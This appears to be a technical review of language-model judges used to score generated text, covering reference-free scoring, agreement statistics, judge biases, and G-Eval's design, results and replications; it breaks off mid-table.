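# Reference-free evaluators for language model outputs: how they are designed and how far their scores can be trusted

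## What a reference-free evaluator is and how its scores are checked

A reference-free evaluator scores a piece of text without comparing it to a known good answer. Most such evaluators today are large language models, usually called "judges". A developer gives the judge instructions and another model's output, and the judge returns a rating, or picks a winner if it is given several outputs. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, catch bad answers in working products and supply the reward when training new models, because human raters are slow and expensive and most open-ended requests have no reference answer. However, a judge always returns a score, and the score alone doesn't show whether it measures anything.

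### One summary, four prompts

*Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a news article about the sprinter Usain Bolt as an example. (NLG, or natural language generation, is the writing of text by machine.) The article reports that Bolt will run for Jamaica at a relay championship in the Bahamas and quotes Garth Gayle, general secretary of the Jamaican athletics association. A model's summary gets the championship right, but then mixes up Bolt and Gayle in one garbled sentence and attaches Gayle's title to the championship. A judge might have to rate this summary from 1 to 5 for consistency, meaning whether its facts match those in the article.

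If the prompt contains a reference answer, here a summary written by a person, the judge can compare the model's summary with it. This helps only with what the human summary covers. If that summary doesn't mention Gayle, the comparison doesn't show whether the sentence about him is wrong.

If the prompt contains the article but no human summary, the judge can check Gayle's title against the article and find the mistake. For this task, the article is arguably more useful than a human summary.

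A prompt may contain only a rubric, which is a set of written grading instructions, such as a description of what earns one point and what earns five. The judge then has a definition of consistency but nothing to check the summary against. It can still detect a garbled sentence, and it can use whatever it learned in training about Jamaican athletics.

Without a reference or a rubric, the prompt is just "rate this summary from 1 to 5", and the score depends on the judge model's own criteria for a good summary as well as its own facts.

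The term "reference-free" rules out only the first of these prompts. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) write the general case as E = f(h, s, r), where the score E depends on the output h, the source material s and the reference answers r. A reference-free method drops r but may keep s. The reference-free prompt that Wang and colleagues used kept the source. It named the task, defined the quality to rate, described both ends of the scale, and then gave the article and the summary. A good result for a reference-free judge of summaries may therefore depend heavily on the article, and it does not necessarily carry over to a judge that grades answers without a source.

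### Why word overlap gave way to model judges

Older automatic scores needed a reference. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of measures that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with summaries written by people. BLEU, the standard measure in machine translation, measures what fraction of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. Both take little compute and always give the same score for the same text and references.

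Word overlap can be a poor measure of quality because two good answers can have very few words in common. The problem is most extreme in conversation, where almost any remark has many sensible replies. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) strung together the ten most common tokens in a conversation dataset (mostly words like "the" and "of", plus punctuation) and submitted that string as the reply to everything. It scored 25.6 on word overlap, 3.6 points higher than a model trained to hold the conversations.

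Overlap also did poorly on summaries, which leave less room for variation. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 automatic measures with expert ratings. For coherence, one common version of ROUGE ranked the summarization systems in an order almost unrelated to the experts', with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Three years later, Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT against the same ratings without giving it a reference. Its average correlation with the human scores for individual summaries was about 0.43, against 0.19 for the simplest form of ROUGE. They also found that when the human ratings relied heavily on a reference, word overlap did very well and ChatGPT's advantage could disappear.

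Scoring without references is older than ChatGPT. USR, for example, built its score from smaller models that Mehri and Eskenazi trained to measure separate qualities of a reply. Large language models made this kind of scoring more convenient, because a developer can measure a new quality by describing it in a sentence or two instead of training a new scorer.

### How a judge produces a score

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. When a prompt ends with "Stars:", nearly all of that probability should fall on the digits 1 to 5. A judge might put 0.6 on "4", 0.3 on "5" and 0.1 on "3". These probabilities are its score distribution. The software can take the most likely digit, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case two runs on the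 same summary may give different ratings. It can also use the whole distribution, as G-Eval does by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

Some judges are general-purpose models that work from a prompt alone. Others are fine-tuned, meaning they are trained further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning changes the model's numerical parameters, so the skill persists across prompts. Prometheus, for example, was fine-tuned to grade by a rubric that the user supplies.

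Some judges rate one output at a time (pointwise scoring), while others pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie (pairwise comparison). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 20 systems require 190 comparisons per prompt. Pointwise scoring needs only 20 ratings, but it can miss small differences, and its scores are more likely to shift when the judge model changes. The practitioner's guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends pairwise comparison for subjective qualities such as tone. It recommends pointwise scoring for questions such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, because the better of two summaries may still be unfaithful.

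### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score is when only irrelevant things change, such as the run or the wording of the prompt. Validity is how well the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Both terms come from educational and psychological testing, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applied them to scores for machine-written text. *LLJ Cards* (2026) requires someone to define the concept being judged, such as "quality", before a judge's scores can be valid. The scores are then valid if they can justifiably be interpreted in terms of that concept.

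The simplest kind of reliability is test-retest reliability, a judge's agreement with itself when it grades the same items again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge can be perfectly reliable in this sense and still have no validity. A judge that always picks the first of two answers would give the same verdicts every time, but those verdicts would have nothing to do with the answers.

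Swapping the order of the answers can expose a judge that favors one position, but it doesn't expose other failures. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will give the same verdict on every run, in either order and under any wording of the prompt. Its verdicts are reliable, but they measure length rather than quality.

A test of a judge must therefore check more than stability. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and to change its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. It tested seven judges in four domains, with human annotators determining which way each edit should move the verdict. At a setting where the judges were stable, they scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts under harmless edits but only 0.319 for responding to edits that altered the relevant quality. They tended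 to detect edits that widened a claim to cover more cases, but mostly missed edits that made a claim more committed, roughly like changing "may cause" to "causes".

Researchers use these words loosely. For example, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts accuracy against human labels as one component of "reliability", although by the definitions above it is evidence about validity. When a paper claims that a judge is reliable, readers need to check what the researchers computed.

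### Measures of agreement

They usually computed one of five numbers. Three are correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together.

Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between two sets of scores is to a straight line. Spearman correlation first replaces the scores with ranks, so only their order counts. Suppose people rate five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives the same summaries 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5. Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is identical, but Pearson correlation is about 0.75 because the spacing is very different.

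Kendall correlation also uses only order, but it compares items in pairs. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five summaries make ten pairs. If the judge swaps two summaries that are next to each other in the ranking and orders the rest correctly, nine pairs match and one does not, so Kendall correlation is 0.8, while Spearman correlation is 0.9. A Kendall figure in one paper is therefore not directly comparable to a Spearman figure in another, even when both describe the same ratings.

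The level at which researchers compute a correlation can matter more than the formula they choose. They can correlate scores for individual outputs, or average each system's scores first and then compare systems. For USR, Mehri and Eskenazi report a correlation of 0.42 for single replies and a perfect 1.0 for whole systems on the same conversations. The system-level figure is higher because averaging cancels a lot of noise and a handful of systems is easy to rank. An evaluator with these correlations can be good enough to choose between two chatbots but still be unreliable for judging a single reply.

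Correlation does not detect a constant error. If a judge rates every summary exactly one point higher than people do, all three correlations equal 1 even though its ratings never match theirs.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on the labels themselves, after removing the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If both raters use each of two labels half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, so raw agreement of 85% gives (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.70.

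The same 85% agreement can give a much lower kappa. If both raters mark 90% of outputs "acceptable", chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to about 0.17. Kappa is also appropriately low for the judge that always picks the first answer. If the better answer is first half the time, that judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance, so kappa is 0.

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally, so on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can weight disagreements by size, and it handles more than two raters. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

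### Position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference

Three systematic errors are common enough to have names. Zheng and colleagues described all three in 2023, and their tests illustrate each one.

Position bias is a tendency to favor the output shown in a particular position. Showing a judge the same pair in both orders tests whether its choice depends on the answer or the position. One common statistic is the distance between one half and the share of wins that go to the first position, counted over both orders. An unbiased judge scores 0, and a judge that always picks the first output scores 0.5. The standard precaution is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This prevents undeserved wins due to position bias, but it does not make the judge better at telling the answers apart.

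Verbosity bias is a tendency to favor longer outputs regardless of quality. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took answers with numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword the list items without adding information, and placed the new items before the originals. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor outputs from its own model or model family. Zheng and colleagues called it self-enhancement bias but could not determine whether their judges showed it. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, but it also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Self-preference is generally hard to establish because a model's answers may win by being better, and it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

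*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found all three problems in judges that handle images as well as text, and found these judges more vulnerable to padding than to order. Norman and colleagues tested text-only judges the same year and found hardly any verbosity bias, but the two studies tested for it differently. *MM-JudgeBias* padded an answer without changing its meaning, while Norman and colleagues looked for a correlation between verdicts and the natural difference in length between two answers.

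### The datasets behind the scores

Researchers need labeled outputs to test a judge. Most of the labels in the experiments discussed here come from five datasets, and they are not all the same kind of label.

SummEval contains 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles, which three experts and five crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat is a collection of human conversations, but researchers who study evaluators generally use the name for the ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi added to it. Three annotators rated each of 360 replies to 60 conversations on qualities such as naturalness and interest. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two models' answers was better. All three record human judgment, much of which is taste, and even SummEval's rating of factual consistency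 is a person's opinion.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests the models that supply rewards in training, using nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Some of the choices are matters of fact, as in the coding part, where one program is correct and the other has a bug. Others reflect a decision about how models ought to behave, as in the safety part, where the chosen answer is often a refusal.

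*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer from a pair. The researchers started from hard questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had one strong model answer each question several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They then paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question, producing 350 pairs in all. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style offers few clues about which is right. The known answers determine which answer in each pair is correct, but the judge chooses without seeing them, so the dataset can test a reference-free judge.

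### Human ratings as a yardstick

When a judge disagrees with a human rating, the rating may be at fault, and SummEval shows that this could happen often. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and got 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. Alpha rose to 0.71 after the experts reviewed their largest disagreements, but they could see one another's scores during this review, so some of the gain may have come from people moving toward the group's view. The average expert score and the average crowd score for the same summary had a correlation close to zero. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar marks on all four qualities, as if they were giving it one overall rating. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, tried the same four qualities, also got agreement of about zero, and kept only two of them.

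The human-written reference summaries were also flawed. Experts rated them 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.16 for a method that copies the first three sentences of the article. Many of the references were bullet points run together, with leftover links to other stories. This may be why giving ChatGPT a reference did not improve its agreement with human ratings in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. When ChatGPT gave star ratings, their average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.417 without the reference and 0.411 with it.

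Careful instructions reduce disagreement between annotators but don't eliminate it. The Topical-Chat annotators were dialogue researchers who did a trial round and then discussed it, yet their scores still correlated with one another at only 0.49 to 0.72, depending on the quality being rated. They also disagreed about what makes a reply good overall. One gave the most weight to naturalness, and another to the use of facts.

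On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed on 81% of votes excluding ties and 63% including them. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% and 66%. This doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than people do, because a judge that usually sides with the majority will agree with a random voter more often than two random voters agree with each other. People were also not very firm in their votes. When the researchers showed them a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have caught their mistakes or may just have been persuasive, and these percentages don't show which.

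Tan and colleagues argue that on difficult questions, people under time pressure may favor the answer that sounds plausible or runs longer, so a judge trained or selected to match them will make the same mistake. Labels based on known answers avoid this problem, but they exist only for questions whose answers someone can check, where a reference-free judge is least needed. Human opinion is still the only standard for judging a travel essay or a piece of advice.

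## G-Eval: a rating averaged over token probabilities

### Scoring a text by how probable it is

Before researchers asked language models for ratings, they used them to score text more indirectly. Software can compute how probable an existing text is, token by token, from a model's next-token probabilities. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) proposed using that probability as a measure of quality, on the idea that a good summary is one a model would be likely to generate when given the article.

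For an article x and a summary with tokens y₁ to yₘ, the score is

BARTScore = Σ ωₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where ωₜ is the weight of each token. Yuan and colleagues weighted all tokens equally, and *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes the score as the average log-probability per token. Suppose a very short summary has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average of their natural logarithms is −1.07. If the writer swaps the last word for a rarer synonym with probability 0.02, the average drops to −1.84, although the summary is no less accurate.

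This version needs only the article. BARTScore can also compute the probability of the summary given a human-written reference, or of the reference given the summary, but then it is no longer reference-free. None of these versions can be adjusted for the quality being measured. On SummEval, Yuan and colleagues used the same article-to-summary probability to score coherence, fluency and factual accuracy.

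In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) described the quality they wanted to score in the prompt. To score fluency, they told the model to generate a fluent and grammatical summary of the article, then computed how probable the existing summary was as a continuation. Changing the instruction changes the score. They tested 19 models and found that a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback did worse than an earlier version in most settings, but left the reason for later work.

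Both methods score a text by its probability, so the score depends on word choice as well as quality, and a value like −1.07 has no meaning on its own. When a prompt asks for a rating instead, the summary is part of the input and only the probabilities of the possible ratings count. An accurate summary in unusual words can still get a 5, but the model must follow instructions well enough to grade it.

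### How G-Eval works

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) builds its evaluator around such a rating. The evaluator scores the coherence of a summary as follows.

1. A person writes a task description, which tells the model that it will get one summary of a news article and must rate it on one quality. The person also writes the criterion. Here it defines coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5, as the collective quality of all the sentences, which should build on one another and not be a heap of related information.
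2. The researchers add the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model continue. For coherence, it wrote three steps: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5.
3. The full prompt combines the description, the criterion and these steps with the article and the summary. It ends with a form marked "scores ONLY", with a blank after "Coherence:".
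4. Software reads the probability of each possible rating and computes the average.

In the second stage, which Liu and colleagues call "auto chain-of-thought", the model writes the evaluation steps before it sees any summary, and the judge then applies the same steps to every summary. The steps are therefore more like instructions for graders than reasoning about a particular text. They can also change what the judge measures. A step that checks whether a summary covers the article's key points, for instance, arguably measures relevance rather than coherence.

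The last stage uses the formula

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

where sᵢ is a possible rating and p(sᵢ) is its probability. The score distribution in the earlier example (0.6 on "4", 0.3 on "5" and 0.1 on "3") gives 4.2. The formula works as intended only if the probabilities of the ratings add up to 1. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, so the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides each rating's probability by the total for all five.

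Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with an article about Paul Merson's row with Andros Townsend, a Tottenham midfielder who came on seven minutes before the end of a match. The summary wrongly describes Merson as the substitute. G-Eval gives the summary a coherence score of 2.59.

### What the averaging was meant to fix

Liu and colleagues noticed two faults in plain ratings. First, one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominates, so the scores vary little and correlate poorly with human ratings. Second, models usually return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces many ties. SummEval has 16 summaries of each article, which form 120 pairs. With only five possible ratings, at least 18 of those pairs must tie, and if 12 of the summaries get a 3, at least 66 pairs tie.

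Averaging can separate summaries with the same likeliest rating:

| | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Likeliest rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Summary B | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 3 | 3.33 |

The judge's probabilities are skewed towards a 4 for summary B but not for summary A, and using only the most likely rating discards that information. However, averaging will break a tie whether or not the summaries differ in quality. Later studies compared the two scoring methods more directly.

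GPT-4 did not provide its token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by drawing 20 ratings for each summary at temperature 1, where tokens are sampled according to the model's own probabilities. The score was in effect the average of these 20 ratings, which adds some noise. In the example above, each average would have a standard error of about 0.14, and the two summaries would be tied or in the wrong order about 6% of the time.

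### The results on SummEval

G-Eval's main result in 2023 was an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. The best earlier evaluator in the comparison, a trained model called UniEval, reached 0.474, while GPTScore reached 0.417 and BARTScore 0.385. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

The averages they printed don't match the correlations they printed for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance:

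| Version of G-Eval | Printed average | Actual average of the four correlations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full method | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4, without probabilities | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4, without evaluation steps | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4, bare request for a rating | 0.479 | 0.465 |
| GPT-3.5, full method | 0.401 | 0.409 |
| GPT-3.5, without probabilities | 0.346 | 0.347 |

The averages for UniEval, GPTScore and BARTScore are correct, so the problem is only in G-Eval's rows. A misprint in the fluency column could explain it. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reprints the GPT-4 results with a fluency correlation of 0.455 instead of 0.506. But with that value the four correlations average 0.523, and fluency would have to be 0.42 to give 0.514.

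The error changes how G-Eval compares with AutoCalibrate, a rival method from *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*. In AutoCalibrate, GPT-4 drafts scoring criteria from expert-rated examples and keeps the criteria that best reproduce the experts' ratings. AutoCalibrate's average of 0.529 is higher than G-Eval's printed average but lower than 0.536, the actual average of G-Eval's columns.

The conclusions about G-Eval's parts are safer because the gaps are similar in both columns. With GPT-4, averaging over probabilities added between 0.01 and 0.02, and so did the evaluation steps. These are small gains on 100 articles, and Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Most of the performance came from GPT-4 itself. In the AutoCalibrate experiments, a single call to GPT-4 with no scoring criteria in the prompt already reached 0.493.

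Averaging helped GPT-3.5 more, by about 0.06. That might be because a weaker model's most likely rating is less informative, or because GPT-3.5 did expose its probabilities, so its averages had no sampling noise. The experiment changed both the model's strength and the access to probabilities, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The choice of judge model mattered more on some tasks than on others. On Topical-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had almost the same average correlation with human ratings, 0.585 and 0.588. On QAGS, a dataset that tests whether the source article supports a summary's claims, the correlation was 0.461 for GPT-3.5 and 0.611 for GPT-4.

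### Why Kendall correlation favored the plain ratings

GPT-4's reported average Kendall correlation was 0.446 without token probabilities and 0.418 with them, so averaging over the probabilities seemed to make it worse by this measure. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to ties, which Kendall correlation counts as neither agreements nor disagreements.

Suppose people rank four summaries from worst to best, which makes six pairs. A judge gives the two worst summaries a 3 and the two best a 4, so it orders four pairs correctly and ties the other two. The usual version of Kendall correlation, which adjusts for ties, gives this judge 0.82. Now suppose that averaging over token probabilities breaks both ties, one correctly and one incorrectly. The judge now has five pairs right and one wrong, but its correlation falls to 0.67.

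So the lower Kendall figure is not good evidence that averaging hurts. Liu and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation, which averaging raises in their results, but the same effect can lower it too. In this example it falls from 0.89 to 0.80. A fairer test would look only at the pairs that the plain ratings tie, and count how often the averages order them as people do.

### A preference for machine-written summaries

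Liu and colleagues also checked whether G-Eval favors text written by language models. They used an existing collection in which freelance writers and GPT-3.5 had summarized the same news articles, and human judges had compared the results. They grouped the pairs by whether the judges preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or called the two equal. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, including the one where the judges preferred the human summaries. The differences were small, with every average between 3.75 and 4.

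They offer two explanations. The first is that good summaries are hard to tell apart. The human judges barely agreed on these comparisons (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). The second is that a model may apply the same criteria for quality when it writes and when it grades, so text from a similar model would meet them particularly well.

The first explanation undermines part of the finding. If the human preferences were mostly noise, the three groups contained much the same mix of summaries, and any general lean towards GPT-3.5 would show up in all of them. In that case, G-Eval may not have overruled many real human preferences. But disagreement among people doesn't explain why G-Eval leaned towards GPT-3.5's summaries. As in other tests of self-preference, the favored texts may simply have been better. Later work has tested self-preference under more specific rubrics. Liu and colleagues worried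 that if G-Eval's scores were used as a training reward, models would learn to satisfy the judge's criteria instead of the real ones.

### Chiang and Lee's re-examination

Later in 2023, Chiang and Lee tested G-Eval's design choices on a version of ChatGPT (*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*). They varied whether the prompt included the evaluation steps and what kind of reply it asked for, averaging 20 sampled ratings in each case. Their SummEval results are Pearson correlations over the whole dataset, so they are not comparable with the Spearman figures above.

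| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation steps, number only (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| No steps, number only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| No steps, free reply | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| No steps, rating and then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| No steps, analysis and then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

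The evaluation steps helped with three qualities and hurt fluency, all by statistically significant amounts. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference to three qualities and lowered the correlation for the fourth, which was whether a reply used the fact supplied with the conversation. Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, because the steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

Prompts that asked for an explanation did better than G-Eval's number-only prompt on every quality in SummEval. Analysis before the rating could help because the model can use what it has just written. But explanations also helped when they came after the rating, and a model can't base a rating on text it hasn't written yet. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating picks one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones, but this is speculative. Even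 the free-reply prompt, which mostly produced a single number, beat the number-only prompt on three of the four qualities, so the wording of the request may matter on its own.

G-Eval's prompt also produced less stable correlations. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3, its correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356. This drop is plausible because G-Eval estimates probabilities by sampling, and a lower temperature concentrates the samples on the most likely rating, which brings back the ties that averaging was meant to remove. The coherence correlation also dropped to 0.308 when they added an opening paragraph telling the model to act as a professional and careful human evaluator, and to 0.325 when the paragraph instead described it as a helpful and honest assistant. When the prompt asked for a rating followed by an explanation, the correlation stayed between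 0.526 and 0.596 under all these changes.

When Chiang and Lee recalculated the GPT-4 correlations from the responses and code that Liu and colleagues had released, they couldn't reproduce the published results either. They also found that the released fluency prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 3, although the human annotators had used a scale from 1 to 5, and that the released fluency results came from a prompt without evaluation steps. The published fluency correlation is therefore doubtful even apart from the averages that don't add up.

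### Replications with newer and open models

Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, reran G-Eval on SummEval with two open models. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, had Spearman correlations of 0.55 for coherence, 0.62 for consistency and 0.52 for relevance, in the same range as the original GPT-4 results. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, did worse on all three (0.38, 0.47 and 0.48). For fluency, both models' correlations were close to zero (−0.01 and −0.07). Herserant and Guigue reused published code where they could, so the faulty fluency prompt might have caused this, but they didn't test it. G-Eval was also slow. Rating coherence alone on one graphics processor took Gemma 80 minutes and Qwen more than five hours, while ROUGE took 11 seconds.

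Other open judges have roughly matched G-Eval's 2023 results without using its design. In *OpeNLGauge*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) had five open models list and explain the errors in each text before giving an overall rating. On QAGS, four of the five had a higher Spearman correlation than G-Eval's published 0.611, and the fifth reached 0.608. Averaging the five models' ratings gave 0.689. On SummEval, *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the small open model Phi-4 had correlations of 0.619 for coherence, 0.555 for consistency, 0.423 for fluency and 0.482 for relevance. Their average, 0.52, is close to that of G-Eval with GPT-4.

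Researchers still use the weighted average. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), for example, computes scores this way for five open judges. But averaging can't spread scores out when the judge puts nearly all its probability on one digit. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), a G-Eval-style judge rated the factual accuracy of 12 summarization systems on news articles, and every system averaged between 4.93 and 5.00. These scores barely distinguish the systems, though the summaries may have been almost free of errors.

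A more basic problem is that the software may take the probabilities from the wrong position in the output. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran G-Eval's four SummEval prompts on seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The prompt ends with "Coherence:", after which a model will often write a space before the digit. Across 44,800 ratings, the most likely next token was never one of the allowed digits. With one small Qwen model and the coherence prompt, the combined probability of all five digits was typically about 0.00001.

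The formula still returns a score in such cases, using whatever probability remains on the digits. These scores sometimes agreed well enough with human ratings, with Spearman correlations ranging from −0.06 to 0.63 depending on the model and the quality. When Guo and colleagues scored the space and the digit together, agreement improved in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and quality, by as much as 0.22, and got worse in the other nine. They recommend checking how much probability the model gives the allowed ratings and what it would write if left to continue. Sampling whole replies, as Liu and colleagues had to do with GPT-4, avoids this error because the software reads a rating that the model has written.

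## How to read a score: most likely rating or average rating

G-Eval averages the possible ratings partly to break ties, but its published results don't show whether it breaks them correctly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this by taking both the most likely rating and the average rating from the same judges' score distributions.

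### The experiment

The four judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a later version of the fine-tuned judge Prometheus. They rated each answer in the pairs from RewardBench and MT-Bench on a scale from 1 to 9. A judge earned one point for rating the better answer higher and half a point for a tie. For MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 1,132 pairs where all the human voters agreed.

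Each judge rated the two answers separately, rated both in one prompt, and named the better one. It did each task with and without writing a short explanation first. With four judges and five test sets (MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench), that makes 120 cases, and the average was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of them. Many of these cases share the same judges and answers, so they are not 120 independent trials. But the gains in pointwise scoring are large. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, in percent:

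| Judge | No explanation, likeliest rating | No explanation, average | Explanation first, likeliest rating | Explanation first, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

Averaging helped particularly on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which contains mathematical solutions and programs. When Llama rated answers without writing an explanation, averaging raised its accuracy there from 64.8% to 81.9%. A correct program and one with a single bug can look almost the same, which may be why they often get the same rating.

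When both answers were in one prompt, part of the gain came from how the results from the two answer orders were combined. Wang and colleagues ran every such prompt in both orders to cancel position bias. For the most likely verdict, they took a verdict from each order and then combined the two. For the average, they merged the probabilities first. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The two verdicts disagree, so the result is a tie, but the merged probability is 0.65, so A wins. In one test with Llama, merging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%, even though both versions used the most likely verdict. The pointwise results are therefore a cleaner test of averaging.

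### What ties do to accuracy

Nearly all of the pointwise gain from using the average rating comes from ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. The average picked the better answer in 72% of those pairs, against 50% for a coin toss, which accounts for 0.17 × 22, or 3.7, of the 4.0 points gained. Llama's most likely ratings tied on 35% of pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 69% of those, which accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

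The G-Eval results lacked this check. The averages break ties better than chance, but they still get about three in ten wrong.

A finer scale does not necessarily reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues changed the scale to 1–99, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 20% of pairs instead of 17%, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. GPT-4o strongly favored multiples of five, so it used far fewer than 99 ratings. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the same with GPT-5, which used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100 and tied on 67% of comparisons between similar answers. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that averaging usually beats the most likely rating, but that the best range of scores depends on the judge and the dataset.

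### Why an explanation narrows the distribution

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four judges did worse at pointwise scoring on RewardBench when they wrote an explanation first, whether the score was the most likely rating or the average rating. For the fourth judge, GPT-4o, writing an explanation first slightly improved results with the most likely rating and slightly worsened them with the average.

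A judge that must rate an answer immediately may spread its probability over 6, 7 and 8, because it could justify each. If it first writes an explanation, such as "clear but lacks detail", the rating has to fit that explanation, and nearly all the probability moves to one digit. The probabilities then no longer reflect the judge's uncertainty about which explanation to write.

Statisticians split the variance of a rating S in the same way, where X is the explanation and E means the expected value:

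Var(S) = E[Var(S | X)] + Var(E[S | X])

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after an explanation, and the second is how much the rating would vary between explanations. Reading the probabilities after a single explanation captures only the first. For a judge that rates immediately, this breakdown is only an analogy, because its probabilities need not match the ratings it would give across many explanations.

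The measured spread fits this account. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings averaged about 0.8 points on the original nine-point scale without an explanation and about 0.3 with one (0.103 and 0.039 after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1).

In a made-up example of how this affects averaging, answer A is correct and answer B has a small error that the judge's explanation doesn't mention.

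| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Likeliest rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
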